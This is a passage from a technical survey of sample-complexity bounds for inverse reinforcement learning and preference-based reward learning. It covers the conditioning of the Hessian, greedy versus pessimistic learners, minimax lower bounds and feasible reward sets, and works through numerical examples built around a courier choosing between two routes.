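Σ = (1/(Nn²)) · Σᵢ Σ_{τ,τ′} x_{ττ′} x_{ττ′}ᵀ,

where τ and τ′ run over all trajectories from the i-th starting state and x_{ττ′} is the difference between their total features. (In the printed proof, one step bounds the squared length of a vector by a quantity that doesn't grow with N, although the vector has entries for every demonstration. Using the trace, as in the pairwise proof, repairs the step and leads to the same bound.)

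This Σ describes the trajectories available to the expert and, apart from the starting states, doesn't depend on what the expert did. Its smallest eigenvalue can therefore be well above zero even when two features differ only on trajectories that the expert almost never takes. The bound accounts for this through n² and g, which both loosen it severely. With four actions and ten steps, n is about a million and n² about 10¹². The paper gives g as e^(−4LB)/2, but a total reward can be as large as TLB in absolute value, so the same calculation gives e^(−4TLB)/2.

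The courier example shows how loose the IRL bound is. With two routes and one step, a demonstration is the same as a comparison. Here n = 2 and Σ averages M/2, and if C is the same in both theorems, the IRL bound requires about 230 times as many choices as the comparison bound for the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues expect that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons would reduce the dependence on n.

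They also consider an expert who picks actions according to their expected future reward, and assume that this quantity, not the reward itself, is linear in the features. The number of actions A then replaces n. But future reward depends on the transitions, so the recovered weights don't define a reward that a learner could use if the transitions changed.

### Choosing a policy afterwards

A small weighted error doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the learner may favour actions that the comparisons rarely include. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has one state and four actions. The true weights on the two features that matter are (−1, 0.1). Of the N comparisons, N−1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The last two columns give the factor √(yᵀΣ⁻¹y), where y is the action's feature vector minus a reference vector v.

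| Action | Features | True reward | Factor with v = (0,0) | Factor with v = (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1,1) | −0.9 | about √N | about 1 |
| a₂ | (1,0) | −1 | √N | 0 |
| a₃ | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | √N |
| a₄ | (0,1) | 0.1 | about 1 | about √N |

All the evidence about the first weight comes from the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The person prefers a₂, the worse action, with probability 0.27. The estimate of the first weight is then positive, apart from unusual samples when N is small, so a₁ seems better than a₄ and a₂ seems better than a₃. A greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄. Its expected loss therefore stays near 0.27 however often it compares a₁ with a₂. (The theorem states 0.1.)

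A pessimistic learner considers all weights that the bound leaves possible and judges each policy π by its lowest value among them. If E is the right-hand side of the bound, this value is

θ̂·(μ(π) − v) − E · √( (μ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹(μ(π) − v) ).

If κ shrinks as 1/N, E shrinks as 1/√N. But for a₁ and a₂ the factor grows as √N, so with v = (0,0) their deduction never shrinks. The pessimistic learner picks a₃ at first and switches to a₄ once E falls below about 0.1. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the greedy learner kept failing, while the pessimistic learner's loss fell towards zero.

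The general guarantee is that the pessimistic learner's loss is at most of order E times the factor for the best policy. The chosen policy's lowest value is at least as high as the best policy's and no higher than the chosen policy's own true value, so uncertainty about other policies doesn't weaken the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the factor for the best policy is at most Λ and N is large enough, every method loses on the order of Λ√(d/N) in some problem.

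The courier's best policy is always to take route A, and with v = (0,0) its factor is exactly ½ at every ρ. As with feature matching, the guarantee for working in the same district doesn't weaken as the features become more alike. But if the data come from a district with ρ = 0.99 and the courier will work in one with ρ = 0, the factor is 3.5, so the same guarantee requires about 50 times as many choices.

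The reference vector v matters more than the paper suggests. Subtracting v doesn't change how any fixed weights rank the policies, but the choice of v determines which policy the learner treats as certain. Zhu and colleagues recommend the feature vector that occurs most often in the data. In the four-action example that is (1,0), the features of a₂, which appears in every comparison. The learner then treats a₂ as certain, makes large deductions for a₃ and a₄, and picks a₁ or a₂ whatever the person answers, which is worse than being greedy. The guarantee still holds, but it isn't useful because the factor for a₄ is now about √N. Pessimism keeps the learner close to the reference, so it helps only if the reference is reasonable.

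The greedy learner's failure also depends on the smallest relevant eigenvalue being 1/N, which shrinks as the data grow. With ten comparisons of a₂ with a₃ instead of one, the chance that most answers favour a₂ drops from 27 to 3 per cent. The 2026 paper *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proves that, when the data are drawn from a fixed reference policy, the greedy learner's expected loss falls exponentially in N for a fixed class of models.

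*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the 2023 result in another way, by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as developers of language models usually do. The best policy then takes every action with a probability within a constant factor of the reference policy's. To reach a loss of ε under this penalised objective, a greedy learner needs only on the order of 1/ε comparisons, provided the data cover the best policy. In the four-action example, one comparison of a₂ with a₃ wouldn't provide that coverage if the reference policy used all four actions.

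### A second source of large constants

The factor 1/g² depends on the range of the rewards, not on near-dependence among the features. If one option is far better than the other, people almost always choose it, so their answers reveal little about how much better it is. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, note that for rewards between −5 and 5 the reciprocal of the smallest slope exceeds 22,000. Zhu and colleagues' bound contains the square of this number, about 5×10⁸, even if the features are uncorrelated.

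Part of this comes from looseness in the proof. As N grows, the covariance of the maximum-likelihood error approaches the inverse Hessian divided by N, which contributes at most one factor of 1/g. That factor can actually occur, as in the courier example at ρ = 0.99. The table gives the number of choices needed for a standard error of 0.1, calculated with the large-sample formula.

| True weights | For θ₁ + θ₂ | For θ₁ − θ₂ |
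|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 510 | 87,000 |
| (8, 2) | 2.2 million | 8.1 million |

With the smaller weights, near-dependence makes the difference about 170 times harder to estimate than the sum. The ratio falls below 4 with the larger weights, mainly because the sum becomes much harder to estimate. This does little harm to imitation, because the courier takes the better route in all but about one in 20,000 of the choices where the features agree.

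Several papers since 2023 have reduced the exponential factor for learners that choose what people compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, compare new responses with those of a recently learned policy, which they update at intervals. The two responses are then similar in quality, which keeps the comparison where the sigmoid is steep. This was the first such online method with a sample complexity that grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. Lee and colleagues removed the exponential from the leading term without special sampling, by separating an initial warm-up phase from the later rounds in the proof. They call the earlier dependence an "artifact of loose analysis". Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend such results to non-linear rewards. The main term in their bound depends on the slope at the best choice,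 and the worst-case slope affects only a lower-order term.

The covariance-weighted norm is still in use. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves a theorem of the same form for a learner that can't fully observe the state, with two added terms that don't shrink with more comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) instead measures how often the learned reward ranks two options correctly. The number of samples needed then depends on the margin between the options and on how well the comparisons connect them.

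A learner that only observes an expert can't choose its comparisons. The expert's behaviour determines how often two features vary separately and how steep the sigmoid is when they do. The Hessian of the likelihood combines the two, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it in place of Σ for experts who act over many steps.

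## Entropy-regularised experts: the 2026 rate and its Hessian

Zhu and colleagues derive their IRL bound by treating a whole trajectory as one choice among all possible trajectories. The bound is very loose because it contains the squared number of those trajectories as a factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remove that factor by working with the expert's individual actions. Their learner knows the transition probabilities, as Abbeel and Ng's does, and has N demonstrations of T steps each. States and actions may be continuous.

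### The loss

An entropy-regularised expert maximises its expected reward plus β times the expected entropy of its actions, summed over the T steps. Let J*(θ) be the largest total that any policy can reach with weights θ, and π_θ the policy that reaches it. If μ̂ is the average feature total in the demonstrations, the learner picks the weights that minimise

L̂(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·μ̂.

This is called the min-max loss because the learner minimises over weights a quantity that contains a maximum over policies. Apart from the expert's entropy, which doesn't depend on θ, the loss is the amount by which the demonstrations fall short of the best policy for θ. Its gradient is μ(π_θ) − μ̂, so at a minimum inside the permitted set of weights, the learner's feature expectation equals the demonstrated one. This is the same matching condition as Abbeel and Ng's, except that the entropy term leaves only one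 optimal policy for each θ.

With unlimited data, the loss also equals β times the expected negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so a learner's excess loss is β times its excess Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert. The KL divergence is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the logarithm of the ratio of each trajectory's probability under the expert to its probability under the learner. With finite data, the loss and the scaled negative log-likelihood agree if the starting state and the transitions are deterministic.

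### Curvature from feature advantages

The term θ·μ̂ is linear in θ, so the Hessian H comes entirely from J*. The learner can compute H for any θ without sampling error, whereas the observer in Ramponi and colleagues' work has to estimate its matrix from trajectories.

1. Let Aₜ be the vector of feature advantages of the action taken at step t. If θ changes slightly, the log-probability of that action changes at the rate Aₜ/β.
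2. The transitions don't depend on θ, so the log-probability of the whole trajectory changes at the rate Z/β, where Z is the sum of the Aₜ.
3. The feature expectation, which is the gradient of J*, therefore changes at the rate β⁻¹E[φ(τ)Zᵀ], where φ(τ) is the feature total of trajectory τ.
4. The total φ(τ) is the sum of its mean, Z, and a remainder that comes from chance in the starting state and the transitions. Neither the mean nor the remainder is correlated with Z, which leaves β⁻¹E[ZZᵀ].

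In every state, the advantages average to zero under the policy, so products of advantages from different steps cancel on average. The result is

H(θ) = β⁻¹ · Σₜ E[AₜAₜᵀ].

Step 2 also gives the Fisher information in one trajectory, β⁻²E[ZZᵀ], which is H/β.

Let p be the probability that the courier takes route A in a given kind of choice. Route A has the feature advantage (1−p)x and route B has −px, so H = β⁻¹E[p(1−p)xxᵀ]. If θ = 0, the courier picks each route with probability ½, so H = M/(4β). For β = 1, the eigenvalues of H are (1+ρ)/4 and (1−ρ)/4.

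For a change u in the weights, uᵀHu is β⁻¹ times the average of (u·Aₜ)², summed over t. It is zero only if the reward u·φ gives no action an advantage in any state the expert visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the changes with uᵀHu = 0 are exactly those that leave the trajectory distribution unchanged. For these changes, the added reward is a shaping term, except possibly in states and actions that never occur. An entropy-regularised expert can take any action whatever its weights, so these changes are the same at every θ. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is positive at one θ, the weights are therefore identifiable at every θ.

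### Why raw correlation is the wrong test

The expert's behaviour reveals the weights only through the advantages, and the correlation between two features can be very different from the correlation between their advantages. The courier with θ = 0 provides four examples. In the second row, morning deliveries add ½ to the time feature and subtract ½ from the fuel feature on both routes, and the equally common afternoon deliveries do the reverse. In the third row, deliveries to the near half of the district add 5 to both features on both routes, and deliveries to the far half subtract 5. In the last row, the learner also records whether it is raining.

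| Features | Correlation between time and fuel | Condition number of H |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ρ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 199 |
| Original plus time of day, ρ = 0.99 | −0.005 | 199 |
| Original plus distance, ρ = 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Original plus a separate rain feature, ρ = 0 | 0 | infinite |

Someone who checked correlations would reject the third set of features, which is perfectly conditioned for IRL, and accept the second, which is as badly conditioned as the first. The rain feature is uncorrelated with the other two, but it has the same value on both routes, so its advantage is always zero and no number of choices can reveal its weight.

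With more than one step, a feature that is the same for every action in a state can still be informative, because the advantage includes future rewards. For example, the price of petrol at the courier's location is the same for both routes when the courier sets off, but it gives one route an advantage if only that route ends near a cheap petrol station.

### The theorem

Let θ* be the weights with the lowest expected loss, which are the true weights if the expert fits the model. Write H for H(θ*), λ for its smallest eigenvalue, and Σ_E for the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals. The effective dimension is

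d* = tr(Σ_E H⁻¹).

Let B_φ limit the length of the feature total from any step to the end, and let B_A limit the length of Z. One can always take B_A = 2TB_φ, and 2B_φ is enough if the starting state and transitions are deterministic. The theorem assumes that β and λ are positive and that the weights have bounded length. It applies once

N ≥ C · (B_A log(1/δ)/(βλ)) · max(B_A d*/β, B_φ),

where C stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. With u = θ̂ − θ* and

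ε_N = d* log(1/δ)/N + B_φ² log²(1/δ)/(λN²),

the following hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The squared error in the Hessian norm, uᵀHu, is at most Cε_N.
- The learner's KL divergence from the expert exceeds that of the best policy in the class by at most Cε_N/β.
- Between the learner and that best policy, the KL divergence in either direction, the squared Hellinger distance and uᵀHu/β all agree up to constant factors.

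The expert doesn't have to fit the model, and the demonstrations don't have to cover every state. If the expert fits the model and only its actions are random, d* equals βd. The leading term of the KL bound is then d log(1/δ)/N, which doesn't include the horizon or any eigenvalue.

Conditioning can affect the result in three places. The first is the leading term, but only through d*. The second is the burn-in, which grows as 1/λ for fixed d*. The 1/N² term in ε_N also contains 1/λ, but after the burn-in it is at most a constant times the leading term. The third is the conversion to ordinary distance, because the squared length of u can be as large as uᵀHu/λ.

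*Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) gives a large-sample formula for the error of estimators of this kind. For the courier with θ = 0, β = 1 and N = 1000, the expected squared error is 1/(Nλᵢ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, and the expected excess KL divergence is d*/(2N) under this formula. The last column uses the constants in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof, with δ = 0.05.

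| ρ | Squared error along the sum | Squared error along the difference | Squared error in the Hessian norm | Excess KL divergence | Burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 12,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 118,000 |

As the features become more alike, the learner imitates the courier equally well, but its estimate of how the courier would trade time against fuel becomes less precise. At ρ = 0.99, a squared error of 0.4 corresponds to a standard error of 0.9 in θ₁ − θ₂. In a district where half the choices conflict, the same learner's expected excess KL divergence would be 0.05, fifty times as large as in the original district.

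The Hessian norm doesn't show this deterioration because, like Zhu and colleagues' weighted norm, it multiplies the large error along the difference by a small eigenvalue. Each eigenvector therefore contributes 0.001 at every ρ. The fast rate in the paper's abstract applies to the squared parameter error in this norm, and the squared error in ordinary distance can be up to 1/λ times as large.

### What the effective dimension hides

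In the table, d* is 2 in every row, but this value depends on how the learner codes the features. If the learner gave route B zero features and route A the features x, H, the courier's choices and the differences between the routes would stay the same, but d* would rise to 3.

The reason is that Σ_E has two parts. If the expert fits the model, randomness in its actions contributes βH, which adds βd to d*. Randomness in the starting state and the transitions contributes the rest. Under the original coding, the courier's average features are zero in both kinds of choice, so it doesn't matter which kind comes up. Under the new coding, the average is x/2, and the number of conflicts in the sample adds noise.

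For example, suppose that 5 conflicts are expected in 1000 choices but 7 occur, and that the courier takes route A in 3 of the 7. A maximum-likelihood learner infers that the courier takes route A in 3/7 of conflicts. With the new coding, only the 3 conflicts with route A contribute to the feature total that the min-max learner matches. It divides these 3 by the expected 5 and infers 3/5.

Almost all of the error added by the extra unit in d* falls along the difference, where the squared error doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The time-of-day shift is far worse, contributing 200 to d*, because it varies the two features in opposite directions, where H is weakest.

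| Coding at ρ = 0.99 | Effective dimension | Data needed for the same accuracy along the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Features x/2 and −x/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Features x and 0 | 3 | 2 times as much |
| Features x/2 and −x/2, plus time of day | 202 | 201 times as much |

So even the leading term can contain a hidden factor of 1/λ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general upper bound on the effective dimension, d* ≤ B_φ²/λ, covers this case and experts who don't fit the model.

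For the courier, the remedy is to replace the known distribution of starting states in the min-max loss with the observed starting states. If only the starting state is random, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. The effective dimension is then 2 under all three codings. A learner who knows how often each kind of choice occurs does better here by ignoring it.

### Where the burn-in comes from

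The proof adapts a method that Ostrovskii and Bach developed for general statistical estimators. Write Δ for the error in the estimated feature expectation. The loss from N demonstrations differs from the expected loss only by the linear term θ·Δ, so its curvature is exact and sampling noise can only tilt it. Since θ̂ minimises one loss and θ* the other, the change in the gradient of the expected loss between them satisfies

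u·(∇L(θ̂) − ∇L(θ*)) ≤ u·Δ.

The left side is the curvature along u, averaged over the straight line from θ* to θ̂. Bounding it from below requires limiting how much the loss flattens along that line. The third derivative of J* is an average of products of three advantages, divided by β². Since the length of Z is at most B_A, this derivative is at most B_A/β times the second derivative per unit of distance, a property called pseudo-self-concordance. Over a distance ℓ, the curvature can therefore change by a factor of at most exp(B_Aℓ/β).

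If θ̂ is within β/B_A of θ*, the average curvature is at least 63 per cent of its value at θ*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

0.63 · uᵀHu ≤ u·Δ ≤ √(uᵀHu) · √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ),

so uᵀHu is at most 2.5 times ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. The mean of ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ is exactly d*/N, and a concentration inequality for random vectors turns this into ε_N. As in Zhu and colleagues' proof, the weak directions have little curvature and, if the noise comes from the expert's actions, equally little noise.

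We still need to show that θ̂ is within Euclidean distance β/B_A of θ*. The argument bounds the error u only in the Hessian norm, which allows u to be large in the direction where the curvature is smallest. To rule this out, uᵀHu must be below β²λ/B_A², and requiring ε_N to be smaller than this threshold gives the burn-in.

The courier's loss flattens in this way. If the estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ moves from 0 to 5, the curvature in that direction falls to 1/38 of its original value, because a courier with that preference would choose route A in 99 per cent of conflicts, and the learner would gain almost no information from observing a few more.

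Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version without a burn-in, which replaces the local argument with the limit B_θ on the length of the weights. This increases the bound on uᵀHu by a factor of up to (1 + 2B_AB_θ/β)². For the courier with B_θ = 1 and N = 1000, this version bounds the squared Hessian norm by about 1.05, while the typical value is 0.002. Three quarters of the 1.05 comes from the term with 1/λ, which exceeds the leading term until about 3,000 choices.

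### One-sided samples

A sample of 1000 choices is far below the burn-in of 118,000, and at ρ = 0.99 it contains only about 5 conflicts. There is a 16 per cent chance that the courier makes the same choice in all of them, or that none occur. If the courier takes route A in every conflict, the likelihood keeps rising as θ₁ − θ₂ grows, so only the limit on the length of the weights keeps the estimate finite. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) explain in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that a finite estimate exists only if no non-zero weight vector is compatible with every choice in the data. Here (1,−1) is compatible with every choice, since it gives both routes the same score whenever the features agree.

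The min-max learner is somewhat more robust under the original coding. It compares route A's lead over route B, measured in conflicts, with the expected 5, so its estimate diverges only if either route leads by at least 5. The chance of divergence is about 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under the coding that gives route B zero features.

None of this matters much for imitation. A learner that concludes from such a sample that the courier takes route A in 99 per cent of conflicts, when the truth is 50, has an excess KL divergence of about 0.008. Using the approach of Foster and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that imitation needs no burn-in at all if the learner maximises the likelihood. When the expert fits the model, the squared Hellinger distance is at most of order

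(1/N) · ( log(1/δ) + d · log(e + B_θB_AN/(βd)) )

for every N. This expression contains no eigenvalue.

Nearly dependent features don't always force a burn-in of order 1/λ, even for recovering the weights. Chardon and colleagues study choices between two options whose feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution. They prove that once N is of order B(d + log(1/δ)), a finite estimate exists with high probability and its excess loss is of the optimal order, (d + log(1/δ))/N. Here B is the larger of e and the length of the weight vector, measured in coordinates where the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so the bounds don't depend on the correlation itself.

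If the courier's x were Gaussian with second-moment matrix M, H would be the same at θ = 0, and the squared error along the difference would still be 0.4 after 1000 choices. But the estimate would almost certainly be finite, because every choice would give a little information about θ₁ − θ₂. The actual courier's information comes in five large pieces, any of which may be missing. The burn-in in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem allows for this case, since the theorem uses only λ and the limits on the features. Chardon and colleagues also find that the Gaussian case is favourable. If one assumes only that large feature differences are rare, the number of choices needed can grow exponentially with B.

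### Slower and more general rates

The same two authors had an earlier bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that

N ≥ (32R²/ε²) · log(2d/δ)

trajectories of sufficient length are enough for the learned policy to come within ε of the expert's value, entropy included. R is the largest absolute value of any feature, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The bound has no eigenvalue and no burn-in, and it also allows for safety constraints on the policy. For an entropy-regularised expert, it implies that the learner's action probabilities differ from the expert's by at most √(2ε/β) on average. It gives no guarantee for the weights.

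With the entropy included, the loss in value is β times a KL divergence, so the two rates are comparable. For the courier with 1000 choices, the 2023 bound limits this divergence to 0.19. Lowering that limit to 0.001, the size of the typical error, would require 35 million choices. The 2023 proof bounds the loss in value by the error in the feature expectation, which falls as 1/√N. The 2026 proof uses the curvature of the loss, which makes the excess loss proportional to the square of that error.

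This is consistent with the lower bound of order σ²/ε² that Li and colleagues proved for imitating a stochastic expert, because their ε is a loss in ordinary value, which can be as large as the square root of the KL divergence.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a related result without linear features. It bounds the excess KL divergence in terms of the size of the policy class. It resolves the ambiguity of the reward by choosing the best least-squares fit, which is unique but may not be the expert's reward.

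*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows the transitions. The learner alternates between improving its policy in K trial episodes and adjusting a reward that separates its behaviour from the expert's. With fixed penalties on both the policy and the reward, the error is of order 1/K + 1/N, even for stochastic experts. The constants depend on the size and complexity of the function classes rather than on an eigenvalue. However, the error is a gap in the penalised objective, which measures how well the learner imitates the expert, not how close its reward is to the true one.

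### How much error is unavoidable

For the Hessian norm, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound that matches the leading term. Pick any weights θ₀ at which H is invertible, and tell the learner that the true weights lie within some small neighbourhood of θ₀. However small that neighbourhood is, once N is large enough every method has, for some true weights in it, a probability of at least one half that

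uᵀHu ≥ cβd/N.

The proof places at least 8ᵈ weight vectors in an ellipsoid around θ₀, far enough apart in the Hessian norm that a good estimate would identify the right one, but so close that they can't be distinguished using N trajectories. Fano's inequality then gives the lower bound, as in Komanduru and Honorio's proof. The constant c is about 0.00014, so only the dependence on β, d and N is informative. When d* = βd, this dependence matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

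A comparison of two experts shows that no method can avoid the factor 1/λ in ordinary distance, a question this lower bound leaves open. Let v be the unit eigenvector of H(θ₀) with the smallest eigenvalue λ, and let the second expert have weights θ₀ + sv.

1. For s up to β/B_A, self-concordance limits the KL divergence between the two experts' trajectories to 0.72·s²λ/β. For N trajectories the divergence is N times as large.
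2. Choose s² = 0.7β/(Nλ), which keeps the total at about ½. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how well anyone can distinguish two distributions with a given KL divergence, every method of guessing which expert produced the data is wrong with probability at least ¼, if both are equally likely.
3. An estimate within s/2 of the true weights would reveal the expert. For at least one of the two, the squared error is therefore at least s²/4, or about 0.17β/(Nλ), with probability at least ¼.

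At ρ = 0.99 and N = 1000, the first courier has weights (0, 0) and the second has about (0.37, −0.37). They behave identically when the features agree. In conflicts, the first takes route A half the time and the second 68 per cent of the time, and five conflicts are too few to tell them apart. No method can guarantee a squared error below 0.07 with more than 75 per cent probability for both couriers. The large-sample error of 0.4 is about six times as large, but both figures grow as 1/(1−ρ).

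For entropy-regularised experts, the factor 1/λ reflects missing information, and only other data or prior knowledge about the weights can compensate for it. In the bound of Ramponi and colleagues for known policy parameters, by contrast, part of the dependence on the smallest eigenvalue comes from the proof.

The relevant quantity is λ/β, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information, not the condition number of H. For a courier with weights (0.8, 0.2), lowering β from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect on choices as raising the weights to (8, 2). This improves the condition number, but only by making the sum of the weights harder to estimate. At ρ = 0.99 and N = 1000, the squared error along their difference, β/(Nλ), falls only from 0.44 to 0.41.

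### The gap under random transitions

When transitions are random, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. The two-expert argument still holds, and the lower bound in the Hessian norm is still βd/N. But the min-max learner's effective dimension now includes randomness in the transitions, just as it included randomness in the starting state in the courier example. This randomness can accumulate over many steps, and it adds a lot to the effective dimension if it changes the features in a direction where H is small.

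A maximum-likelihood learner avoids this penalty in principle. It scores each action given the state in which the expert took it, so how the expert reached that state doesn't matter. If the expert fits the model, the effective dimension of the likelihood is d, which corresponds to βd for the min-max loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that analysing this learner could close the gap, although the analysis would also have to control sampling error in the curvature.

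The estimate is difficult to compute. The min-max loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, but with random transitions the negative log-likelihood is not convex in general. An example with two states and two steps shows this. From the first state, one action always leads to the second state, and the other leads to either state with equal probability. The only demonstration takes the uncertain action, arrives in the second state and acts there. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one choice of weights and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. A descent method could therefore get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

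The remedy for the courier doesn't work when transitions are random, because in that example only the starting state and the courier's own choices were random. It is an open question whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally feasible under random transitions, even for small problems with finitely many states and actions.

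## Estimating every reward that fits the expert: minimax rates without features

Many rewards are usually consistent with the behavior of an expert who always acts optimally, however much data the learner has. Komanduru and Honorio's program returns one of them. Metelli and colleagues study how many samples it takes to estimate them all, which lets the learner choose among them later. They allow the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the time step, so there is no feature matrix to be badly conditioned. Nearly dependent features matter again when someone converts the estimated rewards into feature weights.

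### The set and its distance from an estimate

The horizon is T steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The feasible set, which here requires the expert to be optimal in every state and at every step, consists of the rewards within these limits that have the form

rₜ(s,a) = Vₜ(s) − Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) − Gₜ(s,a).

V can be any function that is zero after the last step, and it becomes the value function of the expert's policy. G is zero for actions the expert takes. For any other action, G can be any non-negative number, and it is the amount by which taking that action once lowers the expected return. Cao and colleagues' formula for an entropy-regularised expert has −β log π(a|s) instead of G, so the policy determines this amount for every action.

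For the courier who always takes route A, the set contains every reward that ranks A at least as high as B in both kinds of choice. The weights must therefore satisfy θ₁ ≥ |θ₂|, which holds for a quarter of all directions. The true weights (0.8, 0.2) qualify, as do (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.2), the last of which would describe a courier who dislikes saving fuel. If the learner knows that the courier's choices never vary, one query for each kind of choice determines the set exactly at every ρ.

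Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference in any state, action and step. For sets of rewards, they use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. An estimated set can therefore fail by leaving out a reward that fits the expert or by including one that is far from every reward that fits. If the Hausdorff distance is at most ε, each reward that fits has a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal values differ from its own by at most order Tε.

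Small errors in the estimated problem cause only small errors in the set. Let q be the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

(T − t + 1) · ( ‖P̂ₜ(·|s,a) − Pₜ(·|s,a)‖₁ + m ),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. The number m is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, and 0 otherwise. The distance between the two sets is then at most 2q/(1+q). To see why, take any feasible reward and put its V and G into the formula with the estimated transitions. The result fits the estimated problem and differs from the original by at most q, but it may exceed the limits of −1 and 1. Dividing it by 1+q brings it back within them and adds at most as much error again.

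### How many queries the set requires

A sample is one query to a generative model, which answers for any state, action and step the learner chooses. The algorithm queries every combination equally often and stops when its confidence limits on the transition probabilities are tight enough. If it already knows the expert's policy, it needs at most

(8T³SA/ε²) · ( log(SAT/δ) + (S−1)·C )

queries, where C is a logarithmic factor. Metelli and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which the expected number of queries is at least

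(1/1024) · (T³SA/ε²) · ( ½ log(1/δ) + S/5 ).

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, T³ becomes T² in both bounds, because the learner can pool its samples across steps.

The lower bound comes from two families of problems. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad final state with probability ½ each, except for one action that reaches the good state with probability ½ + η. The expert doesn't take this action. Since the final state can give a reward at each remaining step, the small advantage η is worth about ηT in total, and a feasible reward must cancel it with a lower immediate reward. To estimate the set to within ε, the learner has to detect an η of order ε/T. This requires on the order of log(1/δ)/η² samples, or T² log(1/δ)/ε². The special action could be any of A actions in any of S states at any of T steps, which multiplies the bound by SAT.

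The additional S inside the bracket comes from the second family. The expert's action leads to each of about S next states with equal probability. Any other action raises half of these probabilities and lowers the other half by a small relative amount η, in a pattern the learner doesn't know. At least 2^(S/5) patterns are far enough apart to give clearly different feasible sets. By Fano's inequality, telling them apart takes information proportional to S, and each sample contributes at most 2η². Predicting the effect of one given value function would take fewer samples, but the feasible set contains rewards for every possible value function, including the one that matches the pattern. Earlier guarantees that compared a single reference reward with its counterpart therefore have SA where these bounds have S²A.

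The bounds agree in their powers of T, S, A and ε but differ greatly in size. For 20 states, 5 actions, T = 130, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 135 million queries and the upper bound about 62 trillion.

### When the expert varies its actions

For an optimal expert, only which actions it takes matters, not how often, because every action it ever takes must be tied for best. A deterministic expert reveals its whole policy in ST queries. If it sometimes takes a second action, the learner has to see that action at least once. Let π_min be the smallest positive probability with which the expert takes any action. Metelli and colleagues prove that even a learner who knows the transitions needs at least

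ST · log(1/δ) / ( 8 log(1/(1−π_min)) )

queries in the worst case, which is about ST log(1/δ)/(8π_min) when π_min is small. A learner who misses the rare action includes rewards that rank it far below the others, and its set is then wrong by at least 1, half the permitted range.

The upper bound adds the corresponding term to the one for the transitions. The added term doesn't contain ε, so it acts as a burn-in. In the example with 20 states, π_min = 0.01 requires at least 150,000 queries, far fewer than 135 million. But the requirement grows without limit as π_min goes to zero.

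The definition is unsuitable for an entropy-regularised expert, which takes every action with positive probability. Treating such a courier as an optimal expert would imply indifference between the routes in both kinds of choice, so only the weights (0, 0) would fit.

### Coverage in place of conditioning

Most learners can't choose which states to query. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) use N recorded trajectories from a behaviour policy, which may or may not be the expert's. Each step also records either an action drawn from the expert's policy or whether the expert would ever take the behaviour policy's action.

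Their learner estimates a recipe that turns each choice of V and G into a reward. They compare the estimated and true recipes at the same V and G, and measure the difference in value along the trajectories of a chosen evaluation policy. Errors in states which that policy never visits don't count. What matters is how well the data cover the evaluation policy:

C* = (1/(TS)) · Σ ( how often the evaluation policy visits (s,a) at step t ) / ( how often the behaviour policy does ),

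where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. If the evaluation policy needs a state and action that the data never include, C* is infinite. A number of trajectories of order

T⁴SC* log K / ε² + T²SC* / (π_min ε)

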